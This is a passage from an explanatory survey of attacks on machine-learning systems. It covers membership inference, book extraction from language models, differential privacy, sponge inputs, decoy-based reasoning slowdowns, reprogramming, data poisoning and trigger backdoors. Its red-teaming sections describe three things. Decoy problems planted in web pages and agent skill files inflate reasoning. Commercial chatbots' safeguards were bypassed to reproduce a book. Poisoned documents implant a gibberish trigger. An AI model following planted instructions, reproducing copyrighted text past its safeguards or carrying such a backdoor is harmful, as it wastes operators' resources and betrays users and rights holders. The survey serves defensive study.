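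"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. One exposes a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everybody else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first would worry anyone. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its attack did far better than the 2017 attack, although it still missed most members of the training set.

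| Training data | Shokri and colleagues | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 1.6% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 (text) | not tested | 1.4% |

If 1% of candidates were members, these rates would make about 46% of the new attack's flags correct on CIFAR-10, 74% on CIFAR-100 and 12% on WikiText-103. The gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data is a poor guide to this risk. The CIFAR-10 models generalised better than models trained on the larger image collection ImageNet, yet were easier to attack at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* suggests monitoring the ratio of test loss to training loss instead. This ratio closely tracks the attack's success, and a model's owner can calculate it without running an attack.

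### Membership or merely a date?

Membership tests on large language models are harder to check because developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't confirm which texts were in it. Several research groups relied on dates instead, treating older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. Some reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

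Critics objected that these tests might only be detecting the texts' dates. Newer texts mention newer events and products, so a simple filter could separate members from non-members without querying the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) credits the objection to four groups, led by Duan, Das, Maini and Meeus. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same pool, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

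The poor results could mean that language models reveal little about membership, or that the attacks were weak because their designers had skipped shadow models to save compute. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They chose each training set at random from a fixed pool of web text, so an attack could not use dates or topics to tell members from non-members. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models per target.

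The attack worked, but not very well. When models made a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The highest figure came from a model with 85 million parameters, while the largest model reached only 0.553. Repeating the data increased the risk, and over ten passes the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Longer texts and those seen late in training were also easier to identify.

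Membership therefore leaves a trace in a language model, but a faint one under normal training conditions. Differences in dates probably explain much of the earlier figures of 0.8. The evidence is less direct for today's largest models, since the experiment stopped at 1 billion parameters and nobody outside a major laboratory could afford to train 128 copies of a model that large.

The highest scores are also only modest evidence that a text was in the training set. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. Half of the pool had gone into training, so random picks would have found about 500. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 2% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

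### Attributes, properties and typical inputs

In attribute inference, the attacker has part of a person's record and wants the rest. For example, an attacker who knows a bank customer's age and town might want the customer's income. They can query the model on the record with each possible income band filled in, and keep the version the model fits best. Kiribuchi and colleagues mention a more sensitive case, in which the attacker takes the known attributes from social media and infers genetic data.

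A correct guess doesn't prove that the customer's record leaked. The model may have learned that people of that age in that town tend to earn a certain amount, which would let the attacker guess the income of somebody who had never banked there. The record leaked only if the guess would have been less reliable had the bank left that record out of training. Otherwise, the attacker has learned something about a group of people and applied it to one of them.

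Property inference targets facts about the whole data set, such as the share of customers from a particular group. The attacker trains some shadow models on data with the property and others on data without it, then trains another model to tell the two kinds apart by their parameters or outputs. The attacker applies this last model to the target to guess whether the target's data has the property. Carlini and colleagues cite a classifier trained on logs from Bitcoin machines, which could reveal whether the machines had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. This would help somebody planning a break-in, even though it exposes no individual log.

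In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs a typical input for one of the model's classes. They start with an arbitrary input and change it repeatedly to raise the model's confidence in class c. With white-box access, each step can follow the gradient, the direction in which the confidence rises fastest:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓ f_c(x; θ)

Here f_c is the confidence in class c and η is the step size. An attacker without θ has to estimate the direction from many queries. How much this reveals depends on the class. If a face-recognition model has one class per person, the typical input for a class may resemble that person's face. In the bank's case, an attacker who recovers a typical criminal payment learns more about the model's rule than about any customer. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat inversion separately from data reconstruction, in which an attacker uses the model's internal values to recover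 particular training records.

### Recovering training text word for word

Language models can reveal the training data itself. Memorisation means that a model's parameters encode specific training data, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce that data in its output. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a known text and check whether it continues with the other 50. The probability of an exact continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, the product would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A high probability for a long and distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorised it.

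In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a passage as extracted if the model would reproduce it at least once in a thousand attempts. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have trained on.

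Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 could be extracted from it, but extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49% of *The Alchemist*. For *The Alchemist*, the figure was about 4% for a similarly sized model from DeepSeek and 6% for one from Alibaba. A model with a low average extraction rate can therefore still have memorised nearly all of a particular book.

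The test behind these figures supplies 50 correct tokens before every passage, so the figures don't mean that a reader could get the whole book. So Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

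Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they answer in a conversational style, have safeguards against reproducing books, and don't show users the probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025. Two models continued a book on request, while the other two did so only after the researchers got past their safeguards. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best results for the same *Harry Potter* book and the cost of generating the text.

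| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the results do not rank the models. This is also an extreme case, since most of the runs recovered 10% of a book or less. Even 4% of this book is about 3,200 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, which does not show that the later chapters were missing from its parameters.

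Both studies included controls to check that their methods did not find memorisation where there was none. Ahmed and colleagues failed to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. Cooper and colleagues also tested books published after training, and found nothing above their threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. These controls are open to the same objection as the membership tests, since new books may simply be harder to predict. Cooper and colleagues avoided this problem with a second control, in which they tested the Books3 titles on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. From one title, *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they extracted only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, which the model could have learned elsewhere.

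If an attacker extracts a long, distinctive passage from a model, that passage must have been in the training data in some form. But failing to extract a text doesn't show that it was absent. Hayes and colleagues could not practically extract any of the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it.

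### Differential privacy

Owners can reduce these leaks by returning labels without scores, removing duplicates from the training data, and using training methods that discourage memorisation. These measures don't guarantee protection, and Carlini and colleagues note that stronger attacks have defeated many of them. An attacker who can slip records into the training data may also be able to make the model leak more about other records.

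Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. It requires the training procedure A to be random in such a way that no single record changes the result much. Formally, take any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. Then A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models for which the attacker's test would return "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

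true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ near 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can be at most about 0.27%. If 1% of the candidates are members, at most about 2.7% of those flagged will be members. These limits hold for every attack, including one that uses the model's parameters. But the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same false-positive rate, the limit on the true-positive rate is about 2% at ε = 3 and above 100% at ε = 8, where it rules out nothing.

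An owner can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's results. A true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as on CIFAR-10, means that the training procedure had an ε of at least about 4.4, if δ is negligible. Attacks can therefore show that a privacy claim is exaggerated, although a failed attack doesn't prove that the claim is true.

This kind of privacy reduces accuracy, because the randomness that hides a record also makes what the model learns less precise. The simplest case is a count, such as a bank publishing how many customers in a district were victims of card fraud. One person can change this count by at most 1. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, makes the count differentially private with δ = 0. At ε = 1, the published number will be off by 1 on average. This shifts the fraud rate by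 0.01 percentage points in a district with 10,000 customers, but by 5 points in one with 20 customers. At ε = 0.1, both errors are ten times as large.

To train a neural network privately, a developer can limit how far each record may move the parameters and add noise at every step. Each of the many steps uses up part of the allowance ε, so the loss of accuracy can be much larger than for a single count. The loss depends on the task, the amount of data and the chosen ε, and rare cases are likely to suffer most, as in the small district. Carlini and colleagues cite research by Feldman and others suggesting that a model may need to memorise some of its data to reach the best possible accuracy. If so, no training method could entirely avoid the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

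Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record at a time. If the same passage from a novel appears in ten records, a procedure with ε = 1 and δ = 0 guarantees only ε = 10 for the passage, which is practically no protection. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the data set as a whole, so property inference may still succeed.

### Auditors and rights holders

People also use these methods for purposes other than espionage. According to Carlini and colleagues, membership inference is by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. Writers also want to know whether a developer trained a model on their books. In two American copyright cases that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

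When an auditor tests the bank's model at the bank's request, the bank is entitled to the result, so there is no attack and none of the three categories applies. This changes if the auditor keeps a list of the customers whose records leak and sells it, because neither the bank nor its customers agreed to that.

An author who extracts their own novel from a model is a harder case, because anybody can buy the text and the secret is that the developer trained on it. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (d'Aliberti, Gronberg and Kovba, 2023) distinguishes privacy, a person's control over their personal information, from confidentiality, which protects any sensitive information shared in trust. The author's test invades nobody's privacy but reveals something the developer wanted to keep confidential.

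Judged by aim alone, this is espionage, because the author is trying to learn something secret about the training data. The definition could exempt people with a good claim to the information, but then nobody could classify the case until a court had ruled on the claim. It is more practical to use "espionage" in a technical sense, as with "fraud". The author's test then counts as espionage whether or not it was justified.

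An author needs a low false-positive rate at least as much as a spy does, because a false positive leads to a false accusation. A membership score like those Hayes and colleagues obtained would be weak evidence. A long verbatim passage would be much stronger, but a short quotation may have come from a review or another website. Failure to extract any text proves little about whether a model was trained on a book. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued the company. Yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the book from any model they tested. Because results vary so much from book to book, they argue that class actions, in which one case stands for many authors, are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

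## Sabotage through requests: exhausting or misusing a running system

An attacker can sabotage a running learning system through its inputs alone, without changing its parameters θ or its training data. The damage comes from the work that the inputs cause. The attacker can send a huge number of ordinary requests, called a flood, or fewer requests that each take far more work than usual. Floods of false alarms also arrive as requests, but they depend on misclassification and exhaust analysts rather than computers.

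Flooding works against any online service and predates machine learning. Raising the work per request takes more skill, because the attacker needs inputs that the particular model processes inefficiently, but a few such requests can do more harm than a flood.

### Why a few heavy requests can be worse than a flood

Suppose the bank's screening model runs on one server, which handles payments one at a time in order of arrival. Each payment takes 0.1 seconds, and an average of 6 arrive per second, at random moments. Queueing theory gives the mean time W that a payment waits before the server starts on it:

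W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the number of requests per second, S is the time the server spends on one request, and E[S²] is the mean of S². The load ρ is the share of time the server is busy, which equals λ times the mean of S. For the bank, λ is 6, E[S²] is 0.1² = 0.01 and ρ is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The mean wait is therefore 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.075 seconds.

Now an attacker adds 0.35 requests per second (about one every three seconds), each taking 1 second. These make up about 5.5% of the traffic but raise the load from 0.6 to 0.95. The numerator of the formula becomes 6 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 1² = 0.41, and the denominator falls to 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so the mean wait is 4.1 seconds.

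| Traffic | Requests per second | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments only | 6 | 60% | 0.075 s |
| With 3.5 extra ordinary requests | 9.5 | 95% | 0.95 s |
| With 0.35 heavy requests | 6.35 | 95% | 4.1 s |
| With 0.4 heavy requests | 6.4 | 100% | grows without limit |

A flood of ordinary requests takes ten times as many requests to produce the same load, yet causes less than a quarter of the wait. The formula squares the service time because other payments pile up behind a long request, so a request that takes ten times as long adds a hundred times as much to the numerator. A real service spreads requests over many servers, so its figures would differ, but long requests and a load near 100% would still cause most of the delay.

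### Sponge inputs

A sponge input makes a model do far more computation than normal. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples* (2020) after noticing that a neural network can use very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same length.

Part of the difference comes from how language models process text. A common word is usually a single token, while an unfamiliar one breaks into several. One wrong letter in "Athazagoraphobia" raises the count from four tokens to seven. The model also runs a round of computation for every token it generates, so an input that leads to a longer answer takes more computation. The rest of the difference comes from hardware. Many of the values inside a network are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

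Shumailov and colleagues searched by trial and error for inputs that take a lot of energy or time to process, and compared them with natural text of the same length. The table shows the largest increases for several tasks in one set of tests, run on a graphics processor with an attacker who knew the model's parameters. In a separate test, English-to-German translation took about 41 times the normal energy and 43 times the normal time.

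| Task | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to French | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| Translating English to German | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Translating English to Russian | 26.4× | 22.9× |

Sponge inputs raised the energy use of image classifiers by only 1 to 3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros. These classifiers scale every picture to a fixed size and then perform the same sequence of steps, so an attacker has little to exploit. The bank's logistic regression would be an equally poor target. Sponge inputs mainly threaten models whose amount of work depends on the input.

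Attackers with less knowledge were less effective but could still cause harm. Inputs found on one translation model raised the energy use of three others by about 1.8 to 2.8 times. On the pronoun task, even random text took 13.5 times as much energy to process as natural text, so some systems are vulnerable to an attacker who knows nothing about them.

The same researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service as paying customers. With 50-character inputs, they raised the response time from an average of 1 millisecond to a maximum of 6 seconds. This 6,000-fold increase is far larger than any in the laboratory tests, but it compares the worst case with a very short normal time. The experiment measured delay rather than translation quality. Still, some answers ran to thousands of characters, which can hardly be a correct translation of 50, even though Azure reported over 90% confidence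 in them. The researchers told Microsoft about the problem.

Delay matters most where a system has to react in time. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system processes traffic too slowly. On a phone, the extra energy use drains the battery. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), researchers have since extended the attack to object detectors and to networks that adjust their computation to each input. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that introduces the slowdown during training instead, which is sabotage by changing the model.

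### Making reasoning models think too long

Reasoning models give attackers a much larger range of computation to exploit. Before answering, these models generate intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, and they generate more of it for problems that seem to need more thought. Providers often hide this text, so users can't tell whether an answer took a hundred tokens or ten thousand.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that an AI application will read while answering someone else's question. The attacker first tests decoys on the target model or a similar one. The attack is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. The model works through the decoy as well as the user's ordinary question, and the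 answer looks normal.

Let q be the user's question, z the material that the application retrieves, and R(q, z) the number of reasoning tokens. The attacker wants altered material z* that makes R(q, z*) much larger than R(q, z) but keeps the answer nearly the same, so that the attack stays hidden. Earlier sponge inputs did not have to preserve the answer.

The researchers tested nine models, using the same decoy for every question. FreshQA's questions are about facts, SQuAD's are about short passages, and the murder mysteries require several steps of deduction.

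| Model and test | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91%, 95% |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100%, 100% |
| o1, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74%, 72% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 6× | 84%, 80% |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 20× | 100%, 99% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 3× | 80%, 66% |

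The factor of 46 is so high mainly because the SQuAD questions normally need almost no reasoning. In each of the three tests on o1, the decoy added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens. The attack therefore adds roughly the same amount of work to each o1 answer, so the relative increase is largest for services that answer easy questions.

Most answers stayed as accurate as before, but Claude 3.7 lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on the murder mysteries, o3-mini lost 10 on the same task, and Grok lost 10 on SQuAD. The samples were small, with 150 questions in total for the murder mysteries and two similar tasks, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

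Decoys also made coding agents reason more. A decoy hidden in a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, multiplied reasoning tokens by 12.7 for OpenCode, 4.3 for Codex and 2.8 for Claude Code. All the programs still passed their tests. These figures leave out some of the waste, because the agents also wrote extra files to solve the decoy. Claude Code's other output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500. Decoys in ordinary code files hardly affected Claude Code, which used 1.1 times as many reasoning tokens as normal.

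Newer models are no more resistant. Under attack, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens on average, and Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900. Kumar and colleagues attribute the increase to newer models' greater reasoning ability, which leads them to use more tokens on any problem.

Later attacks reach models by other routes. *CODE* (2026) poisons the collection of documents that a question-answering system searches. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) targets robots whose models read text in their surroundings. Long reasoning could make such a robot act too late. Another attack, which Kumar and colleagues credit to Li and others, first makes an agent call its tools far too often and then lengthens its reasoning.

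### Attacks on the bill

Many operators rent computing capacity that grows automatically with demand. The queue then stays short during an attack, but the operator pays for the extra capacity. In the bank's case, the heavy requests make up 5.5% of the traffic and raise the work from 0.6 to 0.95 server-seconds per second. To keep each server 60% busy, the bank would need about 58% more capacity.

*Input threats*, part of a guide by the international software-security organisation OWASP, calls this variant "denial of wallet". Kiribuchi and colleagues match energy-latency attacks to "Cost Harvesting", a technique listed in MITRE's ATLAS. An attack that runs up the owner's bill may never slow the service or cause a wrong answer, but it is still sabotage because the attacker aims to make the system wasteful for its owner.

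How much the attack costs the attacker depends on who pays for the requests. An attacker who sends sponge inputs to a service that charges by the amount of computation pays for the extra work they cause. The operator pays if the service is free or charges a flat monthly fee. With a planted decoy, ordinary users send the requests instead of the attacker.

Kumar and colleagues give a price of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, so the 3,050 extra tokens per FreshQA question cost about three cents. Few operators would notice that on one answer. If a popular page carried the decoy and an application read it for a million questions, the extra cost would be about $30,500. The same number of tokens from GPT-5.5 Pro, at $270 per million, would cost about $824,000.

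### Adversarial reprogramming

In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker uses inputs alone to make a model perform a different task from the one its owner intended. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) gives a compact definition. The owner's model computes a function F, and the attacker wants to compute G. The attacker looks for a way to translate their own inputs into inputs for F, called h_in, and a way to translate the answers back, called h_out, such that

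G(x) ≈ h_out(F(h_in(x)))

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that an attacker can make a network perform a task it wasn't trained for. The experiments used six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. In one test, the researchers made the networks count squares. They placed a small picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a pattern computed from the network's parameters. The border served as the program and stayed the same for every picture. The networks still answered with the names of photograph classes, so the researchers chose in advance what each name would mean, such as "white shark" for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

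The networks counted correctly in 97.6 to 99.99% of cases. With other borders, they recognised handwritten digits with 95 to 97.5% accuracy and classified the small CIFAR-10 photographs with 59 to 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy on digits stayed as high when the researchers scrambled the pixels, so the attack doesn't rely on a resemblance between digits and photographs. The networks' original training did matter, since only one of six networks with random parameters recognised digits about as well as its trained version.

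A linear model can't be reprogrammed in this way. If an attacker gave the bank's logistic regression their own data together with a fixed program, the program would only add the same amount to the model's weighted sum for every input. It could push all the answers towards yes or no, but it couldn't change how the model treated the data.

Polyakov's Towards Data Science article presents reprogramming as the most realistic form of sabotage, but Elsayed and colleagues name theft of computing resources as the most direct abuse. They imagine an attacker who makes a photo service's classifier solve captchas, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and then creates spam accounts. They compare the attack to parasitic computing, in which one party gets other people's machines to do its calculations.

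Theft of service is the better description. Other users may notice nothing, and the attacker wants the service to keep running because they depend on it. One test of the aim is whether the attacker would still be satisfied if the owner lost nothing. A thief of computing time would be, while someone who sends sponge inputs would have failed. Reprogramming does waste the owner's resources, so Polyakov's label fits what the owner loses, but the waste is only a side effect. It would be sabotage if somebody ran the foreign task mainly to use up capacity.

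The claim that the attack is realistic is also doubtful. The experiments required white-box access, and anyone who has a model's parameters can run the model themselves. The attacker saves only the cost of running it, and only if a service offers the same or a very similar model for free. With a general chatbot, the elaborate border is unnecessary. A plain request is enough to divert the owner's computing, as when someone gets a shop's free support assistant to write their homework.

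The usual protection against altered inputs is to include them in the training data, but owners can't rely on it to prevent reprogramming. A network trained this way still classified digits with 97.5% accuracy after it was reprogrammed. Checking that inputs look like the service's normal traffic may work better, but Elsayed and colleagues also hid the program and its data inside an ordinary photograph, though this reduced accuracy.

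### Limits that also catch honest users

The standard defence against a flood is a rate limit, which caps how many requests each customer may send in a given time. As with model extraction, it does little against an attacker who needs few requests, and the attacker in the bank example sends only 21 a minute. If the attack uses a planted decoy, a rate limit would restrict the users who happened to read the page containing it. Some services can't limit requests at all. OWASP mentions emergency dispatch and real-time fraud detection, where a limit could block the system's intended work. The bank, for example, has to score every payment, even on its busiest day.

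Limiting the time or energy each request can use addresses the problem more directly. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much natural inputs take before deployment, setting a threshold, and returning an error message for any input that exceeds it. If the bank stopped every request after 0.3 seconds, the attack would raise the mean wait to only about 0.16 seconds, instead of 4.1. But a legitimate payment that needed half a second would get no score, so the bank would have to block it or let it through unchecked. Letting it through would give thieves a reason to make their payments slow to process.

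For reasoning models, honest and malicious requests overlap even more. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 12,595 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but only 3,190 on FreshQA questions under attack. Any cap low enough to stop the attack would also cut the model off long before it finished an Olympiad problem. The cap protects the operator's other customers, but a user who reaches it may have to pay for an incomplete or empty answer instead of getting a slow, correct one.

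An operator can instead set the budget separately for each question. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the effort needed from the user's question alone, since an attacker may have tampered with the retrieved material. A question about a capital city would get a small budget and an olympiad problem a large one. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, because a short question such as "Is this contract valid?" may require a lot of work if the contract is long. The operator could also monitor the reasoning and stop the model early if it drifts from the question. This needs a second model or a set of rules, and either may wrongly flag an unusual but useful line of thought as a decoy.

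Screening for decoys before the model reads them can miss the attacks or make answers less accurate. Three commercial or open-source detectors flagged none of the attacks, probably because a puzzle contains nothing forbidden. When Kumar and colleagues had another model remove irrelevant passages, accuracy fell for both kinds of decoy they tried. If the decoy was woven into facts that the answer needed, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but lowered accuracy, probably because it also removed some of those facts. With a generic decoy, most of the extra reasoning remained and every answer was wrong.

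Spending limits cap the owner's bill, but an attacker who uses up the month's budget in three days shuts the service down for the rest of the month. For systems that must react in time, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for the worst case and adding a safe fallback. A self-driving car whose vision system falls behind might slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver. This prevents a crash, but it also lets anyone who can trigger the fallback stop the car.

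## Sabotage through modification: poisoned data, backdoors and altered parameters

An attacker who changes the model itself does damage that lasts until the owner notices and retrains or replaces it, while floods and sponge inputs stop doing harm soon after the attacker stops sending them.

### Where an attacker can change a model

Polyakov's Towards Data Science article lists four ways to interfere with training: changing the labels of existing records, injecting new records, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the logic of the learning algorithm. An attacker can also edit or replace the finished model.

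A simpler version of the bank's model shows what each of these can achieve. Suppose the bank gives every payment a single suspicion rating. The training data contain 100 legitimate payments, all rated 0, and 100 suspicious ones, all rated 10. To train the model, the bank averages each group's ratings and sets the blocking threshold midway between the two averages, at 5.

| What the attacker changes | Legitimate average | Suspicious average | Threshold |
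|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Labels: 20 suspicious records relabelled legitimate | 1.67 | 10 | 5.83 |
| Added data: 20 new records rated 30, labelled legitimate | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Altered data: 20 legitimate records changed from 0 to 30 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Training code: threshold set three-quarters of the way up | 0 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Finished model: threshold overwritten | 0 | 10 | any value |

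Adding data is the only one of these attacks that requires no break-in. The attacker could make 20 very odd payments from their own account, confirm each one when the bank calls, and wait for the bank to retrain. The bank then lets through a payment rated 7, which it would have blocked before. Relabelling has the smallest effect because the relabelled records are no more extreme than the rest of the bank's data. An attacker who adds or alters records can choose a rating of 30.

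### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses a set of records P to add, knowing that the bank will then train on P together with its own data D. This gives one optimisation problem inside another:

choose P to maximise G(θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over all (x, y) in D ∪ P

Here ℓ is the training loss, and G measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. The inner problem is the bank's ordinary training. In the simple example it has an exact solution, because the average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the records. If the attacker adds m records with rating v, all labelled legitimate, the threshold becomes

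t = 5 + m·v / (2(100 + m))

If v = 30, the attacker can get a payment rated 7 through with 16 records. If the bank discarded every record rated above 10, the attacker would need 67 records. A neural network has no such formula, and testing each candidate P would take a new training run. An attacker therefore has to approximate the answer or use a method that worked on other models.

The attacker's aim determines G. For a thief, G is 1 if the payment rated 7 passes and 0 if it doesn't. For a saboteur, G might be the number of wrong decisions across all payments. A saboteur could add 20 legitimate records rated −30. This would lower the threshold to 2.5, so the bank would start blocking honest payments rated 3 or 4.

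Raising the threshold to 7.5 is harder to classify. It lets the thief's payment through, but it also makes the screening less reliable for the bank. Looking at the direct aim of each step doesn't help much, because nobody wants a higher threshold for its own sake. The poisoning is preparation for fraud if the attacker would be happy for every other decision to stay the same, but sabotage if the attacker is, for example, a rival who wants the bank to miss other people's crimes. The 20 records look identical in both cases, so a later payment rated just under the new threshold, from an account linked to the first, would be better evidence of the aim.

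A thief also has a reason to leave other decisions unchanged, since a drop in accuracy might alert the bank. Polyakov describes an attack in which researchers made imperceptible changes to training examples without altering their labels. The model misclassified the chosen target every time, while its accuracy on test data fell by only 0.2%.

A saboteur with no particular target wants the opposite, and the damage then depends on the share r of the training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the victim's training loss as a mixture:

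L(θ) = (1 − r) · L_clean(θ) + r · L_poison(θ)

If everything in this formula varies smoothly, a small amount of poisoned data moves the parameters in proportion to r. The clean loss rises only in proportion to r², because before the attack it is at its minimum, where its slope is zero. With a tenth as much poisoned data, the clean loss would therefore rise by a hundredth as much.

When Halder and colleagues trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage did follow a power of r, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, which a smooth theory can't explain. They suggest that rare examples are responsible. Limiting the influence of extreme examples during training weakens the poison, but it also loses useful information from rare honest examples. In a simplified model, this trade-off produces exponents below 2, so small doses do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. For real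 language models, this explanation remains a hypothesis. The bank would face the same trade-off if it discarded every record rated above 10, because it would also lose its honest customers' most unusual payments.

### Poisoning, trojans and backdoors

Polyakov distinguishes three attacks by what the attacker can access. In poisoning, the attacker can add or modify training data but has no access to the model. In trojaning, the attacker has the model and its parameters but not the original data. In backdooring, the attacker may have both the model and the original data, and wants the planted behaviour to survive if someone else retrains the model.

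In his account of trojaning, the attacker first reconstructs training data from the model, a step that resembles espionage, and then retrains the model on that data mixed with new examples so that it keeps doing its original job. For backdoors, he cites New York University researchers who planted one in a detector of American road signs. The backdoor still worked after they retrained the detector on Swedish signs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* illustrates the original attack, in which a yellow square on a stop sign made the model read it as a speed limit.

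Most later writers define a backdoor by its behaviour, whatever access the attacker had. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, treat backdoor attacks as a subclass of data poisoning. Cisco (2025) groups together changes to training data, parameters and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model), whether they create a bias, a trojan or a hidden trigger.

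The later usage fits the evidence better, because attackers can now plant lasting backdoors with access only to the public web. Polyakov's distinction still helps an investigator decide whether to look for the attacker among the people who supplied data or among those who could alter the model directly.

### The 250-document result

Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they are trained on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, whatever the size of the training data.

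Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including three repetitions of each setting and runs in which the two smallest models received half or double the usual amount of text.

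The measure of success was perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was therefore trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but was no harder to poison.

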